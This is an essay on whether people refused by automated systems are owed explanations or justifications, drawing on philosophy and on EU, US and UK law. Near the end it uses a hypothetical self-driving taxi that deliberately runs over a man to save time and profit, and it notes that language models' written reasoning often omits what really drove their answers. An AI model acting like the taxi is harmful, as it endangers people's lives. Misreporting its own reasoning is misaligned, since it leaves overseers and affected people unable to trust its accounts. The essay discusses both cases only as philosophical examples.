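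These problems are less serious if the woman puts her question to the lender. People there chose to count missed payments, and they can say why even if nobody can ask the model. Taylor replies that organisations often keep their reasons secret. But they could disclose them, and a right to explanation could require them to. The burden on lenders is also lighter if they have to describe and defend only their general rules. Taylor's first problem remains, since a lender may be unable to say what a large network relied on, and then it can't fully defend the refusal.

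Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how the system works. Taylor compares this to Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists feel, so people can show there is a problem without knowing what anyone thinks.

American employment law already uses outcomes in this way. As Vredenburgh describes, a statistical pattern can oblige an employer to justify how it hires. Under one official rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if an employer hires members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the ratio is 67%, and it may have to defend its methods. Women who complain can reasonably demand a justification without understanding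 those methods. The two sides can then argue about whether the employer has one.

Outcomes are less useful to people in unusual situations. Few of the lender's applicants will have missed a payment while in hospital, so there may be no pattern to find. If there is one, it may only confirm that the lender treats these applicants like everyone else who missed a payment. The lender has already told the woman this, and she thinks it is the problem.

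Another objection is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument about medicine. Doctors' own reasoning is often opaque, and they have long prescribed lithium and paracetamol without fully understanding how the drugs work. If patients benefit from treatments like these, it would be inconsistent to deny them a well-tested AI tool just because nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions.

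This is a good argument against requiring every model to be transparent, but it doesn't excuse a lender from giving reasons. People ask a loan officer why a missed payment should matter, not which neurons fired when he turned down an application, and they would think badly of a bank whose officers couldn't answer. If lenders should meet the same standard whether they use officers or networks, they have to be able to explain why a missed payment should matter in both cases.

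How much the woman has to understand therefore depends on what she wants to argue:

| Her objection | What she has to know |
|---|---|
| The lender shouldn't count payments that people miss in hospital | That missed payments count, and why the lender counts them |
| The model really marked her down for her neighbourhood | How her score depends on her address, from a test or a faithful explanation |
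| The lender refuses too many people who have been ill | Refusal rates for people who have and haven't been ill |
| The lender shouldn't refuse anyone without hearing from them first | Only that it does so |

She needs detailed information about the model only for the objection about her neighbourhood. Some understanding is nearly always necessary, but often it is of the lender's policy, which its staff can describe even if they can't follow the model.

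### Can a decision be justified without being explained?

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that affected people really need a right to justification. On their view, someone who asks for an explanation expects a motivating reason, meaning the consideration that actually led to the decision, and post-hoc methods can't provide one. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give even if nobody knows how the model reached the decision. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't understand it. Two of them, Babic and Cohen (2023), had earlier called explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design".

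Their main analogy is with courts. An American appeals judge who reviews a trial judge's ruling usually asks whether the reasons he gave are sound in law, not what really moved him. She does this even if she suspects that he is too favourable to the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Likewise, when a judge decides whether the "navigable waters" in a statute include wetlands, others can assess his arguments without knowing whether he wants to protect wetlands.

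Babic and colleagues then imagine Tom, who learns that an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A list of SHAP values would not give him a good reason for his place in the queue. A justification would refer to factors such as how badly he and others need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health it would bring. It would also refer to principles, for example that a patient's race should never count.

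In the most extreme version, the queue contains 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The white patients hold the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justified. They consider the possible defence that a random process assigned the places without regard to race. They think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to distribute organs, but might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency.

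The lottery defence reveals a weakness in their position. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom should want to know whether there really was one. A good procedure can justify a decision only if somebody followed it, so the hospital needs a true account of how it produced the queue as well as normative reasons.

Lenders could exploit the same gap. Suppose a network gives the woman a low score mainly because of her neighbourhood, and the lender justifies the refusal by citing her missed payment. A missed payment may be a good reason to refuse someone, but if the lender approves people with missed payments from richer areas, it isn't applying the rule it cites. She can't discover this by examining the justification. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an appeals judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, and hidden reasons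 matter for automated decisions too.

Another of their examples supports the same point. A hospital decides to treat the sickest flu patients first, then finds that Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The principle of treating the sickest first may still justify this result if the white patients really are sicker, but not if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. Somebody has to investigate how the measure works to find out which is true.

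Babic and colleagues are right that a person can often argue about a decision without knowing how the model works. But their claim that justifications need only normative reasons is too strong. A lender that justifies a refusal by citing a rule also has to show that its system follows the rule. It could do this by testing the system on many applications, without explaining every score.

Babic and colleagues give several reasons for wanting justifications. When decision-makers have to state one, others can scrutinise it, which helps to check their power. Justifications also give society a chance to reconsider its principles, as in the flu example. And giving someone a reason can show respect for her even if the decision stays the same. They recognise that organisations may instead use justifications to placate people. They would require justifications mainly when decisions are sensitive or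 distribute scarce resources. For less serious decisions, people might have to ask for one, and nobody would expect one for each trade a financial algorithm makes.

### Reasons that the public can accept

Some philosophers think organisations owe explanations to the public as well as to the people they make decisions about. Taylor describes Seth Lazar's argument that automated decision-making intensifies existing political power. Lazar holds that the people who authorise that power should be able to tell whether others use it legitimately and with proper authority, and that this requires explainability. On this view, a citizen who never claims benefits still has an interest in how the state decides who gets them.

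Jocelyn Maclure reaches a similar conclusion from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Because citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, those who exercise political power over them should justify it with reasons that people of different outlooks can accept. Da Silva reports that Maclure would legally require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

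Maclure answers the charge of a double standard by pointing to the institutions that judges and doctors work within. An individual judge or doctor may reason opaquely, but courts, reviews and professional bodies make them state their reasons and let others challenge them. The institution can therefore be more transparent than the individuals in it. Maclure thinks nothing comparable exists for opaque AI.

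Da Silva replies that much of it already does, at least in medicine. A new AI tool may have to satisfy a research ethics board, succeed in clinical trials and pass a regulator's safety review. A public health service may then assess whether it is worth paying for, and doctors must follow professional guidelines when they use it. At each stage people have to give reasons that others can question, but nobody has to know exactly how the tool works. Da Silva accepts that these checks need strengthening for AI, for example with regular outside audits after a tool goes on sale.

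Maclure's argument can therefore be read in two ways. Public reason might require people to know how a tool works, a requirement many accepted drugs would also fail, or it might require only good reasons for allowing the tool, which can exist even if the tool is opaque. Da Silva imagines a tool that has long worked well for diverse groups of patients and leads to better health than the average doctor's advice. Even if SHAP values gave a strange picture of what influenced the tool's output, Da Silva would investigate further but leave it on the market.

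That seems right for a diagnostic tool. Patients and doctors largely agree on what counts as success, so trials can provide most of the justification. Da Silva also limits the main claim to lower-risk tools that have passed rigorous tests. The argument is less helpful when people disagree about what should count. A lender could show in a large trial that its model predicts default very well, and the woman could accept the results but still think it wrong to count a payment she missed while in hospital.

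Rationing decisions in healthcare are closer to hers. Da Silva cites a widely used standard by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which requires that

- the decisions and the reasons for them are public,
- the reasons are relevant ones that those affected could be expected to accept,
- people can have decisions reviewed and appeal against them, and
- regulation guarantees the other three.

Da Silva argues that health services can meet this standard with opaque AI if they use it to apply publicly stated criteria, such as a patient's chance of surviving an operation. But if nobody can say what criteria a model used to put one patient ahead of another, an appeal panel has no reasons to review. The standard requires much the same things as a normative dialogue, including known grounds, shared standards and somebody who can change the decision. Da Silva has a good case that public reason does not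 require every model to be explainable, but it does require an institution that can say what its model is supposed to take into account, check that it does so, and respond to objections.

Public reason applies most directly to governments, so a private lender might deny that it has any such duty. But Vredenburgh's argument also applies to private institutions that people can't avoid without giving up something as important as access to credit.

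### Giving people justifications

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose that organisations give affected people a justification alongside the usual explanation. The justification would describe the norms and values that guide the use of the system. It should present more than one point of view, invite disagreement, and suit the relationship between the organisation and the person who receives it.

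Kolářová and Schmude use the example of a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, until Austria halted it in 2020. They designed two information sheets for jobseekers. One gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassifications could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that were meant to guide the system's development. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding another sheet about whether the agency met these principles in practice.

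The sheets would supply part of what an explanation of a score leaves out. A jobseeker would learn what the agency was trying to achieve and what others had said against it, which would give her a basis for arguing. The refused woman might similarly learn from a sheet that the lender counts missed payments because they predict default, that it makes no exception for illness, and that some people consider this unfair. But she could not get a reply from a sheet if she objected. Kolářová and Schmude recognise this and call for simple ways to contest a decision. They also think that institutions, not individuals, should be mainly responsible for checking whether a system is legitimate. Otherwise justifications could become like cookie notices, which give people a formal choice that many dismiss with a click.

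Kolářová and Schmude did not test their sheets on anyone. They cite evidence from users in a 2019 project, in which Lee and colleagues designed an algorithm for distributing donated food by working with the people it would affect. Participants could choose which values it should prioritize, such as travel time or recipients' income and access to food. They became more willing to accept its decisions, even when it sent a donation to somebody else. In workshops held by Weitz and colleagues in 2024, people from the public sector said they needed to know about social norms and cultural values to judge whether an AI system matched their own.

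The food project is better evidence for letting people help write the rules than for explaining the rules to them afterwards. The refused woman had no say in whether her lender would count missed payments. Greater acceptance also doesn't show that a justification is good. Kolářová and Schmude warn that organisations can tune justifications to satisfy readers while the system discriminates, so they want to keep factual explanations as well.

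A better experiment would give some refused applicants the lender's reasons for its rules and others only the factors behind their scores. Independent reviewers could then judge the quality of each group's objections, and researchers could count how many good objections led the lender to change a decision.

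## What does the law require: an explanation, a justification or someone who answers?

If the refused woman lives in the European Union, two laws may entitle her to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions about people. The AI Act also covers some decisions in which a person takes part. Neither requires the lender to show that it was right to refuse her, and only the GDPR lets her insist that a person review the refusal.

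### Two rights in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR bars an organisation from making a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her about as seriously. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or her consent, Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

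Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, must provide both the information and the human intervention.

The first right concerns causes, while the second gives her access to a person. But Article 22(3) does not specify what this person has to do. Its wording does not clearly forbid a reviewer from reading the woman's letter and replying, without giving reasons, that the lender stands by its decision.

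People often take part in decisions based on a score, but those decisions can still count as automated. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, states that involving an employee makes no difference unless she has the training and authority to depart from what the system proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had already gone further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender's choice depends decisively on that score.

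According to the IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the Court applied Article 22 to the agency because otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender probably couldn't. This makes the party that has the information responsible for explaining it, but a refused applicant may now have to get her explanation from an agency that can't lend her money. Even if the agency corrects the score, she still has to persuade the lender.

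### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score.

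The ruling was final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused on the ground that the agency had done enough. She went to court again. This time the court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the formula behind the score,
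- the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information CK had received indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the profile that led to the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the good score would not have explained the refusal.

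The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU in 2022, and the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first ruling. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

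The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. The controller cannot just hand over an algorithm, because the judges thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They added that, for profiling like the agency's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result.

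If the agency had withheld the profile it made for the operator, CK was entitled to see that profile too, and the agency had to explain why the two results differed. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sums up the duty as letting people understand which of their data the controller used and how.

Trade secrets can limit what CK sees, but the agency can't set that limit itself. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to pass on. The person must still get some information. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that courts can't apply such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a country can't fix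 the result in advance.

This procedure could also help check whether an explanation is faithful. CK may never see other people's scores, but a judge who has them can ask an expert whether the agency's explanation fits them. Few individuals could carry out that test, even with full access to the data. But the procedure is slow, and CK needed two rounds of litigation to get this far over a phone contract. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so the Vienna court then had to decide what the agency must send her.

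### Which explanations would be good enough?

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The lender that refused the woman could probably meet this requirement by sending her its four-row table and the threshold, since they are accurate and easy to follow. With a larger model, the lender would have to choose a method of explanation, and some popular ones would not meet the requirement.

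A lender might tell her only that she would have got the loan with a high income. This resembles the Court's remark about different data, but it leaves out her payment record, and the Court requires that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used. The lender would do better to mention both her income and her payment record, and to say that changing either would have been enough to get the loan.

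Shapley values would identify both facts but would not show how a change in her data would have affected the result. A letter from a chatbot given the outcome but not the scoring model would fail altogether, however well written, because it would not describe anything the lender had applied.

A lender that uses a large neural network is in a harder position, because it can't use the model's complexity as an excuse, and a post-hoc approximation may be wrong about the person who asks. The Court did not say how accurate an approximation has to be. A cautious lender would test its explanations on people similar to the applicant, or use a model it can describe exactly.

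I doubt that "principles" includes the lender's reasons for counting a missed payment at all. The Court arrived at the word partly by comparing translations of the GDPR (the Polish version refers to "zasady", or principles), and it was describing how a controller uses data to reach a result. Under the EU guidelines that the Court cites, a controller should give "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching" a decision. Because of that "or", a controller can name its criteria without explaining why it chose them.

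For the woman with the false entry, the most useful right may be the simpler right to see the data themselves, which the opening words of Article 15(1) give her. The CJEU points to this right, rather than the right to an explanation, as the means of checking whether data are correct. She can then demand a correction under Article 16.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Parliament added a second right to explanation, now Article 86, to the AI Act in 2023. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained one. Wendehorst had proposed such individual rights in an earlier report for the same Austrian ministry. Wendehorst and Dorffner call Article 86 the Act's only right in the strict sense for affected persons.

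The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". An affected person can ask for them if

- the deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act,
- the decision has legal effects or affects her about as seriously, and
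- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, university admissions, welfare benefits, pricing health and life insurance, and sorting emergency calls. Systems that detect financial fraud don't count as credit scoring. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, safety components of critical infrastructure. It also doesn't apply where other laws restrict the right to an explanation, or where another EU law already provides the same right.

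Another exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. These systems don't count as high-risk. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, notes that suppliers assess this themselves. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 doesn't cover a system exempted in this way. But they argue that a deployer can't escape its duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor task, since it could then avoid explaining anything.

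After the SCHUFA ruling, the GDPR already covers many of the decisions that Article 86 was meant to cover. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that lawmakers must have meant Article 86 to add something, so it must cover any use of a system that is apt to influence the outcome substantially. The Act's recital is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the output. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, Article 86 may apply under the first reading but not the second.

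People at the lender have to describe the system's part in the decision procedure, such as whether a loan officer also looked at the woman's application, because no XAI method can. If an officer made the final decision, the decision's "main elements" plausibly include what the officer took into account, which would be a motivating reason. But Article 86 doesn't require the officer to show that the reason was good, or to listen to the woman's reply.

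### Has Article 86 started to apply?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the sections of the AI Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an online copy of the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for that article.

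People appear to have had this right since August, but Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provision that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. One could conclude that nobody can use the right yet, because no system is legally high-risk until then. This reading has the practical advantage that Article 86 would not temporarily cover systems it will later leave out, since the exemption for low-risk uses is also postponed.

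The opposite reading relies on the text. Article 86 refers to a list that anyone can read, and lawmakers specified which provisions to postpone, down to single paragraphs. If they had wanted to postpone Article 86, they could have named it. I find this reading slightly stronger, but a court could reasonably adopt either. Guides to the new timetable, such as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, cover the delay in detail but don't address this question.

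A less visible amendment, the new Article 111(2), could matter more in the long run. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Taken literally, the clause means a private lender could introduce a scoring model in 2027, never redesign it, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The European Union's commentary on the clause mostly concerns suppliers' requirements and certification, so a court might decide that the clause was never meant to take away borrowers' right to an explanation.

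Even if the right already applies, people may not know that they can use it. Another article of the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that many will learn of the system only this way. That article is in one of the postponed sections. Writing before the delay, Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that an organisation should have to say how it reached a decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system, for example if most of its industry does.

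An individual would have little reason to take these questions to court, because any damages would mostly have to compensate for the lost chance to challenge the decision. A consumer organisation might do so, and according to A&O Shearman, such organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would, among other things, make it easier to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. In mid-August 2026, Kowalski reported that the draft was still before the European Parliament and further negotiations were likely. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, CK still has the rights the Court described.

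### Where EU law does ask for good reasons

Most rules about which reasons are acceptable are in laws about particular kinds of decision. For consumer loans, the main law is Directive 2023/2225, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026. As Wendehorst and Dorffner explain, a lender must assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, spending and other financial circumstances, and must check this information appropriately. It may not use information from social networks or sensitive data, such as health data. The directive also bans discrimination on many grounds.

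A lender that relied on an entry nobody had checked would struggle to show that it had met these duties. The woman with the false entry could therefore argue that the refusal was unlawful as well as unexplained. The rule is less helpful in the version where she did miss the payment because she was in hospital. Her hospital letter is health data, so on a strict reading the rule that protects her privacy could stop the lender from counting it in her favour.

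If an assessment involves automated processing, the directive also lets her ask the lender for a clear explanation, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if the decision isn't based solely on that processing, and the duty falls on the lender, which has the power to grant the loan. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU laws don't provide an equivalent right, so the directive may matter more to ordinary borrowers than the AI Act does.

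The AI Act contains one rule about justification, its ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations may not use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, or if it disadvantages people in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the Commission's guidelines count payment habits as social behaviour. The woman who was in hospital could argue that refusing her over one missed payment is disproportionate. She would probably lose, because a payment record is closely related to lending, but a court would at least have to consider whether the lender's reason was good enough.

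### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law required reasons for credit refusals long before neural networks were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must tell a refused applicant, generally within 30 days, either the specific main reasons or that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, and it isn't enough to say that her score was too low.

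The official commentary on the rule shows that these are causes. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must disclose the factor, such as the age of her car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore gives her a right to know which factors counted against her, but not why they should.

The commentary allows more than one way of picking the main reasons, and the result depends on the comparison, as it does with Shapley values. A lender can compare an applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the threshold, or with all applicants. The commentary describes scorecards that add up points for each factor, but the same comparisons can be made with the lender's table. The applicant just above the threshold scores 66 and differs from the refused woman only in having a clean file,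 so the first comparison would produce one reason, the missed payment. Compared with the average of all applicants, she would lose points for both her income and the missed payment, and income would come first. Her chance of noticing the false entry could depend on which method her lender chooses.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps if the entry came from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. It must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it. In Europe, after the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency itself may have to explain.

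The United Kingdom inherited the GDPR and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the general ban with rules that let organisations make most significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Strict limits remain for sensitive data. Organisations must give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People also keep the right to information about the logic involved, but British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's 2025 interpretation of it.

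| Rule | Who owes the duty | What the affected person gets | Causes, justification or a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, for solely automated decisions | An account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Causes |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The controller, if it relies on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | A person, with no stated duty to give reasons |
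| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Causes, and perhaps the motivating reasons of staff |
| Directive 2023/2225 | The lender | An explanation, a hearing and a review, with limits on what may count | Causes and a person, with some rules about good reasons |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific main reasons | Causes |
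| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A lender that used a credit report | The bureau's name, a free report and a way to dispute errors | Evidence about the data |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The controller, if no person was meaningfully involved | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Some information and a person |

### Do explanations do the work of legal reasons?

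Judges and officials give reasons for several purposes, and lawmakers may expect explanations of AI decisions to serve the same ones. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) distinguish four purposes: making decisions better and more just, supporting due process, authenticating human agency and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations for end users fail to serve the first three, because these depend on how the duty to give reasons affects a human decision-maker. They think such explanations serve the fourth dangerously well.

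The argument about better decisions is convincing when applied to the model. A judge who has to write down her reasons may notice that they are weak and change her mind, while a scoring model gives the woman 50 points whether or not somebody runs SHAP afterwards. But the laws described here bind organisations, whose people can respond to a duty. A lender that will have to describe its procedure has a reason to examine it first, and perhaps to choose a simpler model. It is unclear how often this happens, so the claim is too strong but not clearly wrong.

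CK's demand for an explanation served due process by revealing that the agency had given her one result and the operator another, which is the kind of fact a person needs to contest a decision. But she found this out only because authorities and courts could press the agency, and she had learned almost nothing from the agency's first explanation. An explanation can support due process when someone can check it and someone else has to respond to what the affected person concludes from it.

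The third claim is the hardest to dispute. If giving reasons shows that a person exercised judgment, an account of how a model calculated a score can't show this, because nobody may have considered the woman's case. The GDPR treats human intervention as a separate right, so an organisation that sends a better explanation instead has not complied.

The fourth function is a reason to be cautious about all the others, because a persuasive explanation can get people to accept a wrong refusal. A language model can now write such an explanation for every applicant at almost no cost. CK had been told that her data received equal weighting, which sounds fair. If she had accepted that, she would not have found out that the agency had also rated her a bad risk for a payment of €10 a month.

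## Can an AI system answer for its own decisions?

Suppose the lender uses a language model to handle complaints. The woman who was refused credit writes that she missed her payment because she was in hospital. The chatbot replies that missed payments predict default, concedes that hers may be an exception, asks for recent payslips and then approves her application. She might have had much the same exchange with the credit manager, but the chatbot's good reply doesn't show that it had a duty to answer her.

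### The testimony gap

Most philosophers who have written about the question think that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. The argument for a "testimony gap" extends this conclusion to the statements machines produce. It relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who asserts that a wire is pure copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and she has to defend her assertion if challenged. If she was careless, others can criticise her or stop consulting her, and a professional may be punished. Asserting is therefore an act for which people hold one another responsible. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything, it can't assert anything.

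Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The squawk indicates red things as a thermometer indicates temperature, but the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend. On this argument, a chatbot's statement that the lender had good reason to refuse the woman is like the squawk. It can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it. That person doesn't need to know how the model works inside. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgment and have seen the model prove reliable.

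The comparison with the parrot is weaker than it used to be. A parrot can't draw conclusions from what it squawked, while a language model will usually state that copper conducts and withdraw a claim that contradicts this. The argument is also less sceptical about evidence than it sounds. A clerk who has checked a chatbot's summaries against hundreds of files has good evidence that the next one is accurate, and under the argument, the clerk is the one who vouches for it. A gap in responsibility remains. If the next summary is wrong, the clerk can be at fault for relying on it, but no one else has vouched for it.

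One argument that a machine can't be the responsible party is that it has nothing at stake. On this view, we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine her feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We use a person's face, voice and bearing to tell remorse from annoyance at getting caught, and a machine has no body that would give this distinction meaning. This is controversial, because many philosophers deny that having a mind depends on having an expressive body. The testimony gap doesn't depend on this argument, though. If Brandom is right that asserting requires responsibility, the gap follows from any view on which machines can't be responsible.

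### Partial answerability

In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) accepts that robots are not proper targets of blame but thinks they can be answerable in a limited sense. In his framework, people treat an actor as answerable when they are justified in demanding an explanation from it. They are justified if its action affected someone's interests, or if there is another good reason to ask, such as preserving trust in a care home.

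The explanation is partly subjective because it gives the actor's own reasons, which may differ from the full set of causes. It is also partly objective because others assess its moral quality. It must be sincere and appeal to standards that other people could accept. A patient who explains that she hurts others because it is fun may be sincere, but her explanation does not appeal to such standards. A good explanation can lead people to withhold blame.

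Kropf argues that someone can be asked to explain an outcome they didn't intend. Suppose a robot bumps into a nurse, who knocks into a patient, who spills hot coffee on herself. The patient can reasonably ask the nurse for an explanation, although he didn't intend any of it. Kropf then imagines a robot that leads a group discussion in a nursing home and reveals things that a resident, Tom, had told someone in confidence. This harms Tom's interests just as it would if another resident had done it, so Kropf thinks Tom can demand an explanation from the robot. Its programmed and learned priorities would serve as the equivalent of reasons, and it could display a message that it didn't mean to make him angry.

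This gives Tom a good claim to an explanation, but it doesn't establish that the robot owes him one. If a faulty printer had left his records in the lounge, his interests would suffer in the same way, and he would ask the home for an explanation. Kropf objects that sending every question to the designers would overlook the robot's own contribution and reduce the matter to causes. That is a reason to find out from the robot what it did, but an eyewitness can also provide that kind of information without having to justify anything.

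Sincerity is the hardest condition for Kropf's robots to meet. They can't sincerely endorse a moral standard, so he allows them only a minimal form of sincerity, in which their explanations reliably reflect the processes that guided their actions. Even this is hard for a language model, because its written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

### Blame without a duty to reply

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend the claim in their title, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They describe a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, does the same thing in the same situation. If Travis is ruthless, Altehenger and colleagues see no good reason to deny that Tesber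 is too.

They rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that people are to blame for an act if their lack of desire for what is right or good explains it. For the theory to apply to Tesber, the taxi must be able to have desires, and the absence of a particular desire must explain what it did.

Arpaly and Schroeder favour a theory of desire on which wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. A taxi that learns from rewards for profit would therefore want profit. Altehenger and colleagues argue that most other leading theories also allow machines to have desires. The exception may be the theory that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, because Altehenger and colleagues consider it an open question whether a machine could have such dispositions.

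An absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing could easily have been present. A lack of rain can explain a failed harvest, but aliens' failure to bring everyone eternal life can't, even if their doing so would have saved the crops. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so on this theory they aren't to blame.

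Critics object that a robot is like a manipulated person, because other people gave it its goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless man is ruthless even if a bad upbringing made him so. This is a fair reply about Tesber's character, but the same history matters a great deal to anyone looking for a justification. If programmers could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill, the dead man's family should ask them why they didn't.

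Altehenger and colleagues use "blame" to mean a negative moral judgment and disapproval. They state that blaming Tesber in this sense does not imply that it deserves punishment or has to justify itself. Such blame can still be useful, because people who condemn what Tesber did make clear which standards they hold and may start a discussion with others. If the argument succeeds, an AI system can be blameworthy without being answerable.

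### How well do models defend their decisions?

Whether or not models owe anyone a justification, researchers can test the ones they produce. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. Their test had four steps:

1. The model reasoned about the dilemma, then gave a verdict and a justification.
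2. A judge model identified the type of argument it had used, such as an argument from consequences, and turned the standard objections to that type into questions about the case.
3. The first model answered the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
4. Two judge models scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

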